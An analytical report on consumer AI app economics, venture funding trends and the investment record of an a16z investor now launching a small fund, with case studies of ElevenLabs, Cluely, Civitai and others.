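Consumer spending on AI is growing fast from a small base. Bellomo and Waldock's (2026) study for the data firm PitchBook, *The State of Consumer AI*, puts purchases inside generative AI apps at about $5 billion in 2025, up from less than $200 million in 2022. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*, an article on a report by the research firm Sensor Tower, puts total mobile app revenue that year at $167 billion. If the two firms count similarly, AI accounted for about 3% of that total. AI spending also helped non-game apps overtake games for the first time.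 Much of the $5 billion presumably went to ChatGPT.

A new app must also compete with many more new apps, because AI has made them easy to build. About 2,000 subscription apps launched each month at the start of 2022, and more than 14,700 did in January 2026. Apps launched in 2025 or later earned only 3% of subscription revenue that month, while those from before 2020 earned 69%. New apps have had little time to gain subscribers, so their share should grow, but far more apps are splitting it. Eric Seufert, a mobile-industry analyst who contributed to RevenueCat's report, argues that cheaper software makes finding customers harder and more expensive.

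### What a $20 subscriber is worth

The value of a subscriber depends on how much of each payment the company keeps and how many payments it receives. Suppose an app charges $20 a month and, for the average subscriber, spends $3 on app-store and payment fees and $4 on running the AI model. It keeps $13. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber makes ten payments (1 divided by 0.10), so the app earns $130 from that person before paying for staff or advertising.

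| Share cancelling each month | Average number of payments | Value if computing costs $4 a month | Value if computing costs $10 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | $260 | $140 |
| 10% | 10 | $130 | $70 |
| 20% | 5 | $65 | $35 |

Suppose the company spends $50 on advertising to win each subscriber. If 20% of subscribers cancel each month, it makes $15 on each one when computing costs $4 a month and loses $15 when computing costs $10. If only 5% cancel, it makes money either way.

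The bottom row is close to reality for many apps. If 6.1% of monthly subscriptions survive twelve renewals, as at RevenueCat's median AI app, the average loss is about 21% a month. For other apps it is about 18%. (Real cancellations are heaviest at the first renewal, so these rates overstate what a typical subscriber pays in the first year.)

Moore and Moore report that 68% of ChatGPT's paying users were still paying in month 12, which implies a loss of about 3% a month. If that rate lasted, a subscriber would make more than 31 payments and be worth about $410 at the lower computing cost, compared with a little over $60 at the median AI app. The real gap is probably smaller, because RevenueCat counts a subscription as lost even when the customer only switches plans, and nobody knows whether ChatGPT will keep subscribers at that rate for years. But even half the difference would let OpenAI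 spend far more than a startup to win the same customer.

Free trials add to the cost. At the median app, about a third of trials lead to a payment, so if each trial uses $3 of computing, the company spends $9 on trials for every customer it gains. Heavy users can cost even more. If nine subscribers cost $4 a month each and one heavy user costs $60, the average is $9.60, and the heavy user is probably the least likely to cancel. Some apps charge extra for heavy use, but in RevenueCat's study, apps that combined subscriptions with other charges were more common in the bottom group.

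Cheaper models would help. In the example, when 10% of subscribers cancel each month, a fall in computing costs from $10 to $4 raises the value of a subscriber from $70 to $130. But competitors get the same saving, and if they force the price down from $20 to $14, customers get the whole gain. Users may also expect the newest and most expensive model, or ask the app to do more. Bellomo and Waldock wrote in June 2026 that computing costs remained high for AI apps and that better models kept raising consumers' expectations. Two months earlier, a16z's podcast episode *Network Effects, AI Costs, and the Future of Consumer Investing* (2026) discussed whether these costs threaten consumer founders more than competition does.

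A startup can charge more instead. Bellomo and Waldock collected prices from roughly 300 consumer AI companies and found that nearly a fifth charged over $100 a month. They think such prices work mainly for professionals, who can use a product in place of a service they would otherwise pay for. Apps for everyone else have to compete with the assistants' free versions. OpenAI can afford to serve hundreds of millions of people for free, and it has begun to show them ads. Only about 5% of its users pay, which is discouraging for a startup selling something similar.

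### Funding for consumer AI

Investors put about $89 billion into consumer AI companies in 2025, 72.5% more than in 2024, according to another PitchBook study, *VC Investment in Consumer AI* (Bellomo and Riccio, 2026). Most of it went to OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and the robotaxi company Waymo. The rest raised $17.5 billion across 658 deals, up only 3.6%. The Next Web cited the $17.5 billion figure in its article on Mido but didn't mention that it excludes Waymo. Bellomo and Riccio also estimate that 12% of roughly 26,000 AI companies, or about 3,100, sell to consumers.

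PitchBook defines consumer AI more broadly than most people would. Bellomo and Waldock's breakdown for nearly the same period includes $8.2 billion for personal finance and insurance and $3.3 billion for consumer robots. Content creation, which covers video, music, writing and app-building tools, received $3.8 billion, and AI companions and chatbots received $138 million. The kinds of apps Kim backed at a16z therefore probably raised much less than $17.5 billion.

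Competition from ChatGPT does not seem to have deterred investors in every category. Content creation accounts for about 28% of ChatGPT messages, yet funding for startups in that area rose 85%. Education accounts for about 10%, and funding there fell 65%. A few large deals can swing totals of this size. Bellomo and Waldock think an education startup needs something a general model cannot easily reproduce, such as its own course material, recognized qualifications or contracts with school districts.

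Early-stage funding was tight in 2026. Bellomo and Hu (2026) calculated in *Mind the Gap* that young consumer AI companies sought $4.18 for every dollar they received from investors in the second quarter, against a ten-year average of about $1.80. Founders were also on course to seek only $3.2 billion over the year, 39.5% less than in 2025, and only about 6% of the startups in the year's groups at Y Combinator, a well-known training program for founders, were consumer companies. Venture firms had nearly $280 billion raised but not yet invested, so they were choosing to put it elsewhere.

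With fewer investors bidding, a new fund like Kim's can get lower prices and better terms, and Bellomo and Hu advise limited partners to give more money to early-stage specialists for that reason. The same figures would also fit the skeptics' view that there are few good consumer startups, and low prices help a fund only if some of its companies become large.

An investor can make money even if the startup does not stay independent. Bellomo and Waldock count 49 acquisitions of consumer AI businesses in 2025, up from 25 in 2024. Some of the buyers have their own assistants. Moore reports that Meta acquired Manus, whose AI agent does research and office tasks, for an estimated $2 billion in December 2025, and that OpenAI acquired the open-source agent OpenClaw two months later. In July 2026, SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier that year, had a pending $60 billion all-stock deal to buy Cursor,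 according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Sales on that scale are rare, and the value in consumer AI is very concentrated. At the end of 2025, private companies in the field worth at least $1 billion had a combined value of $1.4 trillion. The top ten held 79.4% of it, up from 61.7% a year earlier. The others were still worth about $290 billion together, a large amount relative to a $100 million fund. Although Kim does not need to find the next OpenAI, he probably needs at least one company that people keep paying for after an assistant offers them something similar for free.

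## What became of the companies Kim backed

Kim's reputation rests largely on ElevenLabs. Investors valued it at $22 billion in September 2026, 20 times its valuation when a16z co-led its Series B. Much less is public about the other companies he backed. They include Function Health, which sells health tests; BeReal, a photo app that a games publisher bought; and Cluely, whose founder has admitted giving a reporter a false revenue figure.

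### How a16z came to invest in ElevenLabs

Kim heard about ElevenLabs from the founder of Captions, who had used the product and thought it was the best audio AI available. He then spoke to Mati Staniszewski, ElevenLabs' co-founder and chief executive, and realized that other investors wanted the deal and he was not the favorite. Kim told Sourcery that he packed in two minutes and called his assistant from an Uber to ask for a flight to London that left in 90 minutes. He and ElevenLabs agreed on terms within four hours of his landing.

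This story comes from Kim himself, and it is mainly about winning a deal. Other investors had evidently noticed ElevenLabs too, or he would have had no reason to hurry. But winning deals matters a lot in venture capital, because an investor who spots a great company earns nothing if the founders take someone else's money.

A16z co-led ElevenLabs' Series A with Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to Latham & Watkins (2023), the law firm that advised the two men. Li, Kim and Moore (2023) reported in *Investing in ElevenLabs* that the product already had more than 1 million registered users, less than six months after its launch. Those users had generated over ten years' worth of audio, and companies such as the audiobook service Storytel had begun to adopt the technology.

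Wilson Sonsini, ElevenLabs' law firm for the deal, says the same three investors co-led the Series B, but Confino names only a16z as the leader.

### From $9 million to $22 billion

In a post about its September share sale, ElevenLabs (2026) said it was valued at $9 million in its first funding round, in 2022. Confino cites PitchBook's figure of $100 million for the Series A. Bloomberg's *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion* (2026) reports that Sequoia led a $500 million investment in February. Dina (2026) notes in *‘Let our people share in some of the value’* that employees had also sold $100 million of shares in September 2025.

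| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First round | $9 million |
| May 2023 | Series A | About $100 million |
| January 2024 | Series B | $1.1 billion |
| January 2025 | Series C | $3.3 billion |
| September 2025 | Employee share sale | $6.6 billion |
| February 2026 | Series D | $11 billion |
| September 2026 | Share sale | $22 billion |
| Early 2027 | Possible round, still in early talks | $33 billion |

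A16z appears to have first invested in ElevenLabs at the Series A, so the elevenfold rise before that went to earlier backers. No one has yet invested at the $33 billion valuation. That figure comes from a Bloomberg report citing unnamed people, which Stanciuc (2026) relays in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*. ElevenLabs declined to comment.

Stanciuc also points out that the company likes valuations that are multiples of 11, a play on its name, so these prices are partly a matter of negotiation and taste. The $22 billion figure comes from a sale of $300 million in shares, about 1.4% of the company, to a group led by the investment firms Wellington and T. Rowe Price.

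### How fast ElevenLabs' revenue grew

The sources agree that ElevenLabs' revenue grew very quickly but differ on some figures. In *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (Dina, 2026), Staniszewski says the company took about 20 months after releasing its first realistic speech model in early 2023 to reach $100 million in ARR, another ten to reach $200 million and five more to reach $300 million. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, adds outside estimates for 2026 in its profile *ElevenLabs*.

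| Date | ARR | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About September 2024 | $100 million | Staniszewski, in Dina |
| About July 2025 | $200 million | Staniszewski, in Dina |
| End of 2025 | Over $330 million | ElevenLabs, February 2026 |
| End of 2025 | $350 million | ElevenLabs, later in 2026 |
| End of March 2026 | About $450 million | Sacra |
| April 2026 | Over $500 million | ElevenLabs |
| June 2026 | $600 million | Sacra |
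| September 2026 | $600 million | ElevenLabs, in Stanciuc |
| November 2026 | $700 million | One unnamed person, in Stanciuc; Sacra |

The two company figures for the end of 2025 may both be right, since $350 million is "over $330 million". The 2026 figures are harder to reconcile, because $600 million in both June and September would mean that ElevenLabs stopped growing over the summer and then added $100 million in about two months. More likely, someone rounded a figure or repeated an old one. The general trend is much more reliable than any month-to-month change.

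ARR is also a loose measure. One investor told Fortune (2025) that much of what startups report is "vibe revenue" from customers who use a product only temporarily. ElevenLabs's revenue is probably steadier than that of many AI startups because it has large customers such as Deutsche Telekom. Its revenue figures come from its own statements, unnamed people and outside estimates. The agreement between these sources is weak confirmation, since Sacra may rely on the company's announcements.

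Revenue growth also explains only part of the rise in ElevenLabs's valuation. Investors paid about 33 times annual recurring revenue in February, based on the $330 million figure, and about 37 times in September. If the new round goes ahead at $33 billion, they will pay about 47 times, and the valuation will have tripled in about a year while revenue roughly doubled. Stanciuc suggests that Anthropic's record stock market listing, which made early backers huge gains, may be encouraging investors. If that enthusiasm fades, ElevenLabs's valuation could fall even if its revenue keeps growing.

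### What the gain comes to, and how much of it is cash

A fund that spent $10 million on ElevenLabs shares in the Series B, at a $1.1 billion valuation, would have bought about 0.91% of the company. If that percentage had stayed the same, the shares would have been worth $200 million in September 2026, 20 times what they cost.

But dilution will have reduced the percentage. ElevenLabs' Series D investors bought about 4.5% of the company, and its Series C, about $180 million at $3.3 billion, accounted for another 5.5%. Together those rounds would cut an earlier investor's percentage by about a tenth. Shares for employees would cut it further. With an assumed total dilution of 20%, the fund would own about 0.73%, worth $160 million, or 16 times its cost. (The September sale did not dilute anyone, because the buyers bought existing shares.)

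Series A shares did far better. The valuation grew 220-fold, from $100 million to $22 billion, which is a 154-fold gain for Series A investors assuming 30% dilution.

A16z's actual return is private, but it is probably lower than either multiple because the firm kept buying shares. Pulse 2.0's *ElevenLabs* reports that a16z bought considerably more in the Series D than it needed to keep its percentage steady. If the imaginary fund had added $50 million at the $11 billion price, its new shares would have doubled to $100 million, and its whole stake would be worth $260 million on a cost of $60 million. That is 4.3 times its money, although the dollar profit is larger.

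All of this value is on paper, and there is no public record of a16z selling any ElevenLabs shares. ElevenLabs describes the September deal as an employee share sale and lists a16z among the existing investors that bought more. Dina reports that existing investors also sold shares, but does not name them. Staniszewski wants the company ready for a possible stock market listing in the next two to two and a half years. a16z may therefore not be able to sell on the open market until late 2028 or 2029, more than five years after it first invested.

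Kim is relaxed about such delays. He told Sourcery that he thinks more about how large a company is becoming than about selling soon, because size loosely translates into the ability to sell later. He added that large private companies now let employees sell shares without going public. This approach is reasonable, but a limited partner judging his record would still want to know how much cash his investments have returned.

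### Whether ElevenLabs is evidence for a consumer fund

By September 2026, enterprises accounted for 55% of ElevenLabs' revenue. If the same split applied to its $600 million of annual recurring revenue, other customers were paying about $270 million a year. That would be a large business on its own, and it supports Kim's view that people will pay for a specialized AI product.

But not all of that $270 million comes from ordinary consumers. Li and colleagues described the early users as creators and developers, including independent authors making audiobooks and game makers voicing minor characters. Many of them use ElevenLabs to earn money, so they have a stronger reason to keep paying than someone who tries a voice app for fun.

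A16z filed its 2023 announcement about ElevenLabs under Enterprise, although Kim was on the consumer team. *The Voice of AI* (Bajaj and Siegel, 2026), a Stanford business school case study, treats ElevenLabs as a supplier of voice infrastructure that had to decide whether to become a much broader AI platform. The consumer share of its revenue may keep shrinking. ElevenAgents, which lets organizations run AI agents that talk to customers, more than tripled its annual recurring revenue between February and September and now handles over 15 million conversations a week.

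ElevenLabs also differs from the companies that The Next Web expects Mido to back, because it trains its own voice models and sells access to them, though it pays larger labs for some models. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how a startup would do if it bought all of its AI from other companies and sold only to individuals.

In Kim's favor, he backed ElevenLabs when its popularity with individual creators was one of the main signs of its promise, and businesses later became customers too. Other consumer AI startups may also start with individuals and then attract businesses. But a limited partner who wants to invest in consumer AI should hesitate to treat ElevenLabs as proof that the market works.

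### Function Health, Partiful, Slingshot AI, Captions and BeReal

Function Health is better evidence that Kim can pick a company that individuals will pay. It sells memberships that include regular laboratory tests. A16z led its $53 million Series A in 2024, and in November 2025 Function announced another $298 million in funding at a $2.5 billion valuation. But the service depends on blood tests as well as software, so it is less clearly a consumer AI product than a chatbot or a photo editor.

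Slingshot AI is closer to Mido's intended focus. It makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, and said in July 2025 that it had raised a total of $93 million. The podcast host Fabri credits Kim with leading rounds in Function and Slingshot. Captions raised $60 million in July 2024 at a $500 million valuation. It has since renamed itself Mirage and, like ElevenLabs, develops its own models. Partiful raised a $20 million Series A led by a16z in 2022.

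BeReal has a clearer outcome. The app asks users to post an unedited photo once a day, at a time they do not choose. A16z and the venture firm Accel co-led its $30 million Series A in 2021, and Apple named it iPhone app of the year in 2022. Its popularity faded, and in June 2024 the French games publisher Voodoo announced that it would buy the company for €500 million. A16z probably made money, since it invested before the app became famous, but its share of the proceeds is private. Press reports put BeReal's value at around $600 million in 2022, so investors who bought at that price probably gained little or nothing.

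| Company | Kim's known role | Funding or sale | Cash for a16z |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Board observer | Shares sold at a $22 billion valuation, September 2026 | None known |
| Function Health | Board observer | $298 million at $2.5 billion, November 2025 | None known |
| Captions (now Mirage) | Board member | $60 million at $500 million, July 2024 | None known |
| Partiful | Board member | $20 million Series A, 2022 | None known |
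| Slingshot AI | Credited with leading a round | $93 million in total by July 2025 | None known |
| Cluely | Made the investment and announced it with a colleague | $15 million from a16z, June 2025 | None known |
| BeReal | On a16z's list of his investments | Sale to Voodoo for €500 million, June 2024 | Yes, amount private |

Apart from the ElevenLabs price, these figures are one to four years old, and any of the companies may have gained or lost a lot of value since. Funding totals are an especially poor guide to success because they don't show how much investors can get back.

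The one known sale is also of a social app that a16z backed before ChatGPT existed. Partiful is mainly a social product too. The closest tests of Kim's judgment in consumer AI are therefore Captions, Slingshot, Cluely and the part of ElevenLabs that sells to individuals. None is known to have returned any money, which is normal for investments made since about 2022. But it means Mido's limited partners would have to judge Kim's AI investments almost entirely on valuations.

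### Cluely's revenue claim

Cluely makes a desktop assistant that listens to conversations, reads what is on the screen and suggests what to say, while staying hidden from the other people on a call. Its founder, Roy Lee, became known for Interview Coder, which helped people cheat in programming interviews. Columbia University suspended him in March 2025 over allegations that he had used AI to cheat in interviews when applying to Amazon, Meta and TikTok, 404 Media reported. The next month he announced $5.3 million in funding for Cluely and invited people to "cheat on everything".

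Lee turned down Kim's first request for a meeting because he was not raising money. Kim offered to meet without discussing an investment, and a16z eventually put in $15 million. Kim and Zhou (2025), in *Investing in Cluely*, emphasized the startup's ability to win attention. Its growth team had seven members, each with more than 100,000 followers. Kim and Zhou also reported early contracts with businesses, particularly for sales teams, and meaningful subscription revenue within weeks of launch.

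That summer, after a16z had announced the investment, Lee falsely told the news site TechCrunch that Cluely's ARR had jumped from $3 million to $7 million within a week. He retracted the claim on 5 March 2026, calling it the only "blatantly dishonest thing" he had said publicly online, according to Speak's *Cluely CEO Roy Lee Admits Lying About $7M Revenue Numbers Last Year*. Telecomlive's *Silicon Valley’s hottest AI metric is also its least trusted* reports that he gave the true figure as $5.2 million.

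The false figure was therefore about 35% too high. In the post, which longform.social reproduces, Lee split the corrected total into $2.7 million from consumers and $2.5 million from businesses. He also gave a consumer "run rate" of $3.8 million, another sign of how loosely founders use these terms. The correction also comes from Lee, though he posted payment records from June 2025 to support it.

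If the lower number is right, Cluely still grew very fast. It reached $5.2 million after only about two months on the market, more than the median consumer AI company in Moore and Andrusko's sample reached in its first year. The retraction doesn't show that Lee misled Kim, who had already invested and could presumably see the company's accounts. But it does weaken one of Kim's public defenses of Cluely's heavy spending. He told Sourcery that he would worry if the spending were reckless, but that the product had good margins and Lee had said a couple of times that he was profitable.

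The bigger doubt is whether the customers stayed. Kim had said on a16z's podcast that he backed Cluely because Lee knew how to turn attention into paying customers. But at a conference about four months after the $7 million claim, Lee deflected questions about sales and retention, according to *Cluely CEO Roy Lee at TechCrunch Disrupt*. He said only that Cluely was doing better than he had expected and was "not the fastest growing company of all time". The company has since shifted from cheating toward note-taking for business meetings, a crowded market.

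Cluely's current revenue and retention are not public, so it is too early to call the investment a failure. But it is the clearest example of Kim backing a company for its momentum, and its early growth is not known to have given it a lasting advantage.

### Complaints about the products

A description of Cluely also appears in the sharpest criticism of a16z's portfolio. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) presents a survey by the watchdog group The Midas Project of the 18 a16z investments it considers most notorious. Johnston argues that many of the companies broke rules knowingly or designed products to exploit gaps in consumer protection, and that "the firms profited, and the public paid the costs." He objects that a16z funds such companies while spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy.

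Two of Johnston's examples match companies on a16z's list of Kim's investments. One is Cluely, a startup that wants to make it normal to cheat with AI on dates, tests and job interviews. The other is a site that hosts thousands of models for making deepfakes, 96% of them aimed at identifiable women. Johnston says people have used the site's models to make sexualized content about children. This description fits Civitai, where users share image-generation models. Other companies in the survey have no known link to Kim. Doublespeed, for example, runs fake social media accounts and got its funding through a16z's Speedrun program.

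404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn* reported that a16z had led Civitai's $5.1 million seed round. The site let users offer "bounties" for AI models of specific people, and 404 Media found that it made money from sexual images created without their subjects' consent. A16z's profile lists Civitai among Kim's investments, but it is not clear whether he made the decision to invest.

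A16z did not respond to either 404 Media or Johnston. Civitai confirmed the investment in a press release minutes after 404 Media contacted it, but the release did not answer the complaint. Civitai later changed its rules, and in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models and images depicting real people. The ban partly met the objection, but it came well after a16z had invested.

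Kim does not seem to have replied publicly about Civitai. He told Sourcery, in a discussion of AI regulation in general, that rules tend to lag behind the technology and often fit it badly by the time they arrive. He supports protections for critical uses but opposes heavy-handed regulation. Those views explain why he might not want a new law on image models, but they don't justify a16z's funding of a site that already allowed the abuse.

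Kim has defended Cluely more directly, writing with Zhou that Lee's approach might look controversial but followed a deliberate strategy, and that the product was useful in meetings and customer calls. Lee told 404 Media that the tool would feel like cheating at first, but "if we win, nobody will think this is cheating." After criticism of a launch video in which he used Cluely on a date, Lee said dates were not a real use for the product, Fortune reported.

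Lee has a point that people often come to accept tools that once seemed unfair, such as calculators in some exams. But the comparison works only if everyone knows about the tool and can use it. A job applicant who secretly reads out an AI's answers deceives the employer and may take the job from an honest candidate. In their case for the company, Kim and Zhou discuss demand and distribution but not that harm.

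ElevenLabs faces a related problem, since criminals can use cloned voices for fraud and political groups can use them to fake statements by their opponents. Staniszewski told Fortune in 2023 that the company did not support unauthorized deepfakes and would always take action against them. ElevenLabs also said that part of its Series B money would pay for safety measures. Unlike a product sold for cheating, a voice generator has many honest uses, so the debate is more about safeguards than about whether the company should exist.

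Investing 101's *A Fungible Worldview*, a response to the Cluely round, blames such investments partly on the size of venture funds. It argues that the more money an investor has to spend, the less any single choice seems to matter. That may apply less to Mido, because the $15 million that a16z put into Cluely would be 15% of a $100 million fund, and Kim would have to think harder about a similar check. Some limited partners may also ask about the products. A university endowment, for instance, might not want to fund a tool whose founder advertised it for cheating on exams.

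### The investments that nobody lists

Johnston says that he chose some of a16z's worst investments and that his survey is not a full picture of the firm. The lists of Kim's successes are selective too. A16z's profile names 11 companies, and the firm has also published posts by Kim about investing in two more, Hilbert and Oboe. Sourcery names eight. The Next Web's August 2026 article on Mido names only ElevenLabs, Function Health, Partiful and Slingshot AI, leaving out Cluely, Civitai and BeReal.

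There is no complete public list of Kim's investments. His *Investing Profile* on NFX, a database founders use to find investors, lists 12, while a16z's own pages mention 13. The a16z profile says he invests "primarily" in consumer AI and gives examples, so it may leave out companies that closed or never became well known. A16z's list of investments by the whole firm omits companies that have not given permission. The disclaimer beneath the firm's announcements says the companies mentioned are not representative of all its investments.

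The missing companies matter because they cost money. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of 13 startups. One returns 16 times its cost, like the Series B example above, and the rest return nothing. The investor gets back $160 million on $130 million, a modest gain before fees. A second investor who backed the same successful company and 29 failures would lose $140 million, but both could truthfully say they were early backers of that company.

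Kim's real results may be much better than either example, since Function has risen in value and BeReal returned some cash. They also depend on how much he invested in each company. An investor who puts $50 million into a failure and $2 million into a winner can lose money overall despite having picked well. To judge Kim's record, a limited partner would need the date, cost, current value and cash proceeds of every investment he was responsible for, including those a16z has written off.

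## Whether a $100 million fund can compete with multi-billion-dollar firms

Kim built his record with a16z's money and name behind him. At Mido he would have around $100 million, less than 1% of what a16z raised in January 2026, and a16z would be one of his competitors. A small fund can do well from companies that would barely affect a large fund's returns, and it can buy shares early, when they are cheap. But large firms can outbid it for those shares, offer founders more help and keep investing as a company grows.

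### What a16z raised in 2026

According to Horowitz (2026) in *Why Are We Here?*, the largest part of a16z's January fundraising, $6.75 billion, is for companies that are already growing fast. The Apps and Infrastructure funds have $1.7 billion each, a fund for defense, manufacturing and similar industries has $1.176 billion, and biology and health have $700 million. Another $3 billion is for other strategies. The Apps fund would probably compete with Mido most directly.

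Horowitz justifies the raise by saying that a16z's mission is to ensure that America wins the next century of technology, starting with AI and crypto. He does not explain in the post why a firm this large should earn good returns.

a16z also raised a $2.2 billion crypto fund in May and the $1.1 billion Machine Age Fund in August, according to *a16z Raises $1.1 Billion For The Machine Age Fund* (2026), an announcement from its law firm, Cooley. The Machine Age Fund invests only in hardware, according to The Next Web's *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*, so it doesn't compete with an investor in consumer apps. On 31 August, a16z also enlarged its growth fund to $8.5 billion, bringing its total for the year to about $20 billion. Its previous big raise, in April 2024, brought in $7.2 billion.

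George and Raghuram (2026) announced the August increase in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*. They wrote that, apart from ChatGPT starting to replace the search engine, consumer AI "is barely even a thing yet", but they expect it to be transformational. Kim's former colleagues therefore see much the same opportunity as he does, and they have the money to pursue it.

### How much the winners have to be worth

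These figures are illustrative, not Mido's or a16z's terms. A $100 million fund that charges 2% a year for ten years spends $20 million on fees and invests $80 million in startups. Its managers want to return $300 million to the limited partners, three times their money, after keeping 20% of the profit as carried interest. The limited partners' $200 million profit is the other 80%, so the total profit must be $250 million. Including the original $100 million, the fund needs $350 million in proceeds, about 4.4 times what it invested.

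If the fund owns 5% of each successful company when that company is sold or listed, those companies must be worth $7 billion in total.

A $1.7 billion fund on the same terms needs $5.95 billion in proceeds. It can afford bigger stakes, and if it owns 15% of each company, the companies need a combined value of about $40 billion. That is less than six times the company value the small fund needs, although the larger fund has 17 times as much money.

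Still, a moderate success helps the small fund much more. A 5% stake in Function Health, at its last known valuation of $2.5 billion, would be worth $125 million, which is more than the $100 million fund itself and over a third of the proceeds it needs. A 15% stake held by the larger fund would be worth $375 million, about 6% of what that fund needs. A small fund therefore has less reason to push founders toward the extreme growth that Harrison blames on very large funds.

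The result depends heavily on how much of each company the fund still owns at the end.

| Stake at exit | Company value needed by the $100 million fund | Company value needed by the $1.7 billion fund |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $11.7 billion | $198 billion |
| 5% | $7 billion | $119 billion |
| 10% | $3.5 billion | $60 billion |
| 15% | $2.3 billion | $40 billion |
| 20% | $1.8 billion | $30 billion |

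If dilution cuts the small fund's stakes from 5% to 3%, it needs another $4.7 billion worth of successful companies. With 10% stakes, it would need half as much as it would at 5%. For a fund this size, the price it pays and the share it keeps matter almost as much as which companies it picks.

Billion-dollar consumer AI companies outside the top ten were worth a combined $290 billion at the end of 2025. The small fund's $7 billion is about 2.4% of that total, and the large fund's $40 billion is about 14%. The comparison is a little unfair to a16z, since its Apps fund can also back companies that sell to businesses.

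Critics have long doubted that very large funds can find enough big winners. *a16z Just Raised $15B. Here's How They Did It* (Dominguez, 2026) summarizes their complaint as too much money chasing too few deals. Carta's Peter Walker writes in *A16z Raised 15 Billion as VC Concentrates at the Top* (2026) that Andreessen Horowitz's $15 billion raise makes sense only if you believe the value of private companies at exit will break every previous record over the coming decade.

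That record fell within months. SpaceX listed at $1.7 trillion in the second quarter, more than all exits of US venture-backed companies in the previous decade combined, according to the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), published by PitchBook and NVCA, the American venture industry's trade association. SpaceX also agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. A 15% stake in a company sold at that price would bring in $9 billion, well over the $5.95 billion that the larger fund needs. If AI keeps producing companies of that size, large funds can reach their return targets much more easily than they used to.

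Tripling investors' money is hard for a fund of any size. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, the median fund started in 2019 stood at 1.33 times the money investors had paid in, counting paper gains. A fund needed 3.01 times to reach the top tenth. If Mido's limited partners were satisfied with double their money, the $100 million fund would need $225 million in proceeds, which would require 5% stakes in companies worth a combined $4.5 billion.

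Several moderate successes may also not be enough. The investment firm VenCap found that 92% of early-stage funds that tripled their investors' money had at least one investment that could return the entire fund, according to 0100 Conferences' *Beyond Fund Size*. To return its entire fund from one investment, the small fund would need a 5% stake in a company worth $2 billion, and the large fund would need a 15% stake in one worth about $11 billion. VenCap concludes that size does not determine whether a fund succeeds, as long as it fits the stakes the fund can buy and the exits it can expect.

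### Buying shares early

Kevin Ryan, whose firm AlleyCorp raised a $335 million fund in July 2026, argues for investing early (Garfinkle, *Kevin Ryan’s AlleyCorp raises new $335 million fund*, 2026). He had just invested in a company valued at $25 million, with $500,000 in revenue. He said that once a bet is obvious, the company is worth $20 billion and it is too late. ElevenLabs' first backers, for example, already had a large paper gain when a16z invested.

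At recent prices, a $100 million fund could buy an entire typical seed round. The median seed round in the first half of 2026 raised $3 million, according to PitchBook and NVCA. GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records*, citing the first-quarter edition of their report, put the median seed-stage startup's valuation at $18.4 million before the new money. An investor who bought a whole $3 million round at that valuation would own about 14% of the company. If the company then sold a fifth of itself in each of three later rounds, the stake would fall to about 7%.

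With $80 million, a fund could pay for about 26 of those rounds if it kept no money for later. If it held 7% of each winner, the winners would need to be worth just under $5 billion in total, so the $7 billion in the illustration is not wildly pessimistic or optimistic.

The same fund could pay for only four median Series A rounds, at $19.4 million each. It would therefore have to invest mostly at seed or take small parts of later rounds that others lead. Kim's best-known investments at a16z, including ElevenLabs, Function Health, Partiful and BeReal, were at Series A. At Mido he would probably have to choose companies earlier, with less evidence of whether people use the product and keep using it. He has some experience of that from Uncommon Projects.

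Early shares also cost more than they did, as the median seed valuation has more than doubled since 2021. At half the 2026 price, the same $3 million would have bought about 25% of the company instead of 14%. These medians cover all kinds of startups, though, and weak demand for young consumer AI companies may let Mido pay less.

### Where large firms have the advantage

Large firms compete with small funds for seed rounds. In the second quarter of 2026, a16z made 32 seed or pre-seed investments, the fourth most of any investor in the United States. It also made 31 at Series A or B, more than anyone else. PitchBook and NVCA explain that firms with very large funds can afford to pay a high price early to get a sizable stake before the company becomes more expensive.

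Suppose Mido offers $2 million for 10% of a startup and a large firm offers $4 million for the same 10%. A founder who cares mainly about price would take the larger offer. Matching it would take 5% of the $80 million Mido has to invest, while $4 million is only 0.3% of the $1.36 billion the larger fund has to invest. The large firm may also hope to invest $100 million later, so overpaying by $2 million now matters little to it.

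Larger funds can also more easily maintain their stakes through later rounds. At the median round sizes for the first half of 2026, a company would raise about $283 million across its Series A, B, C and D. To keep a 10% stake throughout, an investor would have to put in $28 million, which is more than a third of the small fund's investable money and about 2% of the $1.7 billion fund's.

But buying more shares later can lower a fund's multiple while increasing its profit in dollars, as in the ElevenLabs example. Limited partners in a small fund may well prefer the higher multiple.

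George and Raghuram also describe teams at the firm that introduce startups to customers, find them executives, raise their public profile and advise them on sales and pricing. Fees can pay for staff like these. The firm's actual fees are private, but a 2% fee on $15 billion would be $300 million a year. A $100 million fund charging 2% would have $2 million a year for all its expenses, including salaries, rent and lawyers.

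Much of the help in that list, such as designing pay plans for salespeople, is more useful to a company with hundreds of employees and corporate customers than to a five-person consumer startup. But the startup might benefit a great deal from a16z's marketing, especially if Kim is right that attention is what gets consumer AI companies started.

In an interview in the PitchBook and NVCA report, Zullo, who runs a smaller venture firm, says small funds cannot outmarket the big ones and that one trying to be a "junior version" of them is "dead in the water". Dua, who also runs a smaller firm, says in the same interview that they have to compete on their partners, their ideas and how they treat founders one-on-one. Her firm's partners are former operators who help companies directly instead of handing the work to a separate team. Kim ran growth and finance teams at Snap, so he could offer similar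 help, but only to a limited number of companies at once.

Some investors choose to stay small for this reason. Ed Sim of Boldstart Ventures told The Wall Street Journal that his firm's three partners have to work with only 10 to 12 new founding teams a year (*Boldstart Ventures Raises $250 Million AI Fund, Looking to Move Fast*, 2025). He sometimes agrees on an investment the same day he meets a founder. Speed alone is not much of an advantage over a16z, though, since Kim was working there when he rushed to London to win the ElevenLabs deal. Boldstart also has a $175 million fund for investing more in companies it has already backed, which a first-time manager is unlikely to have.

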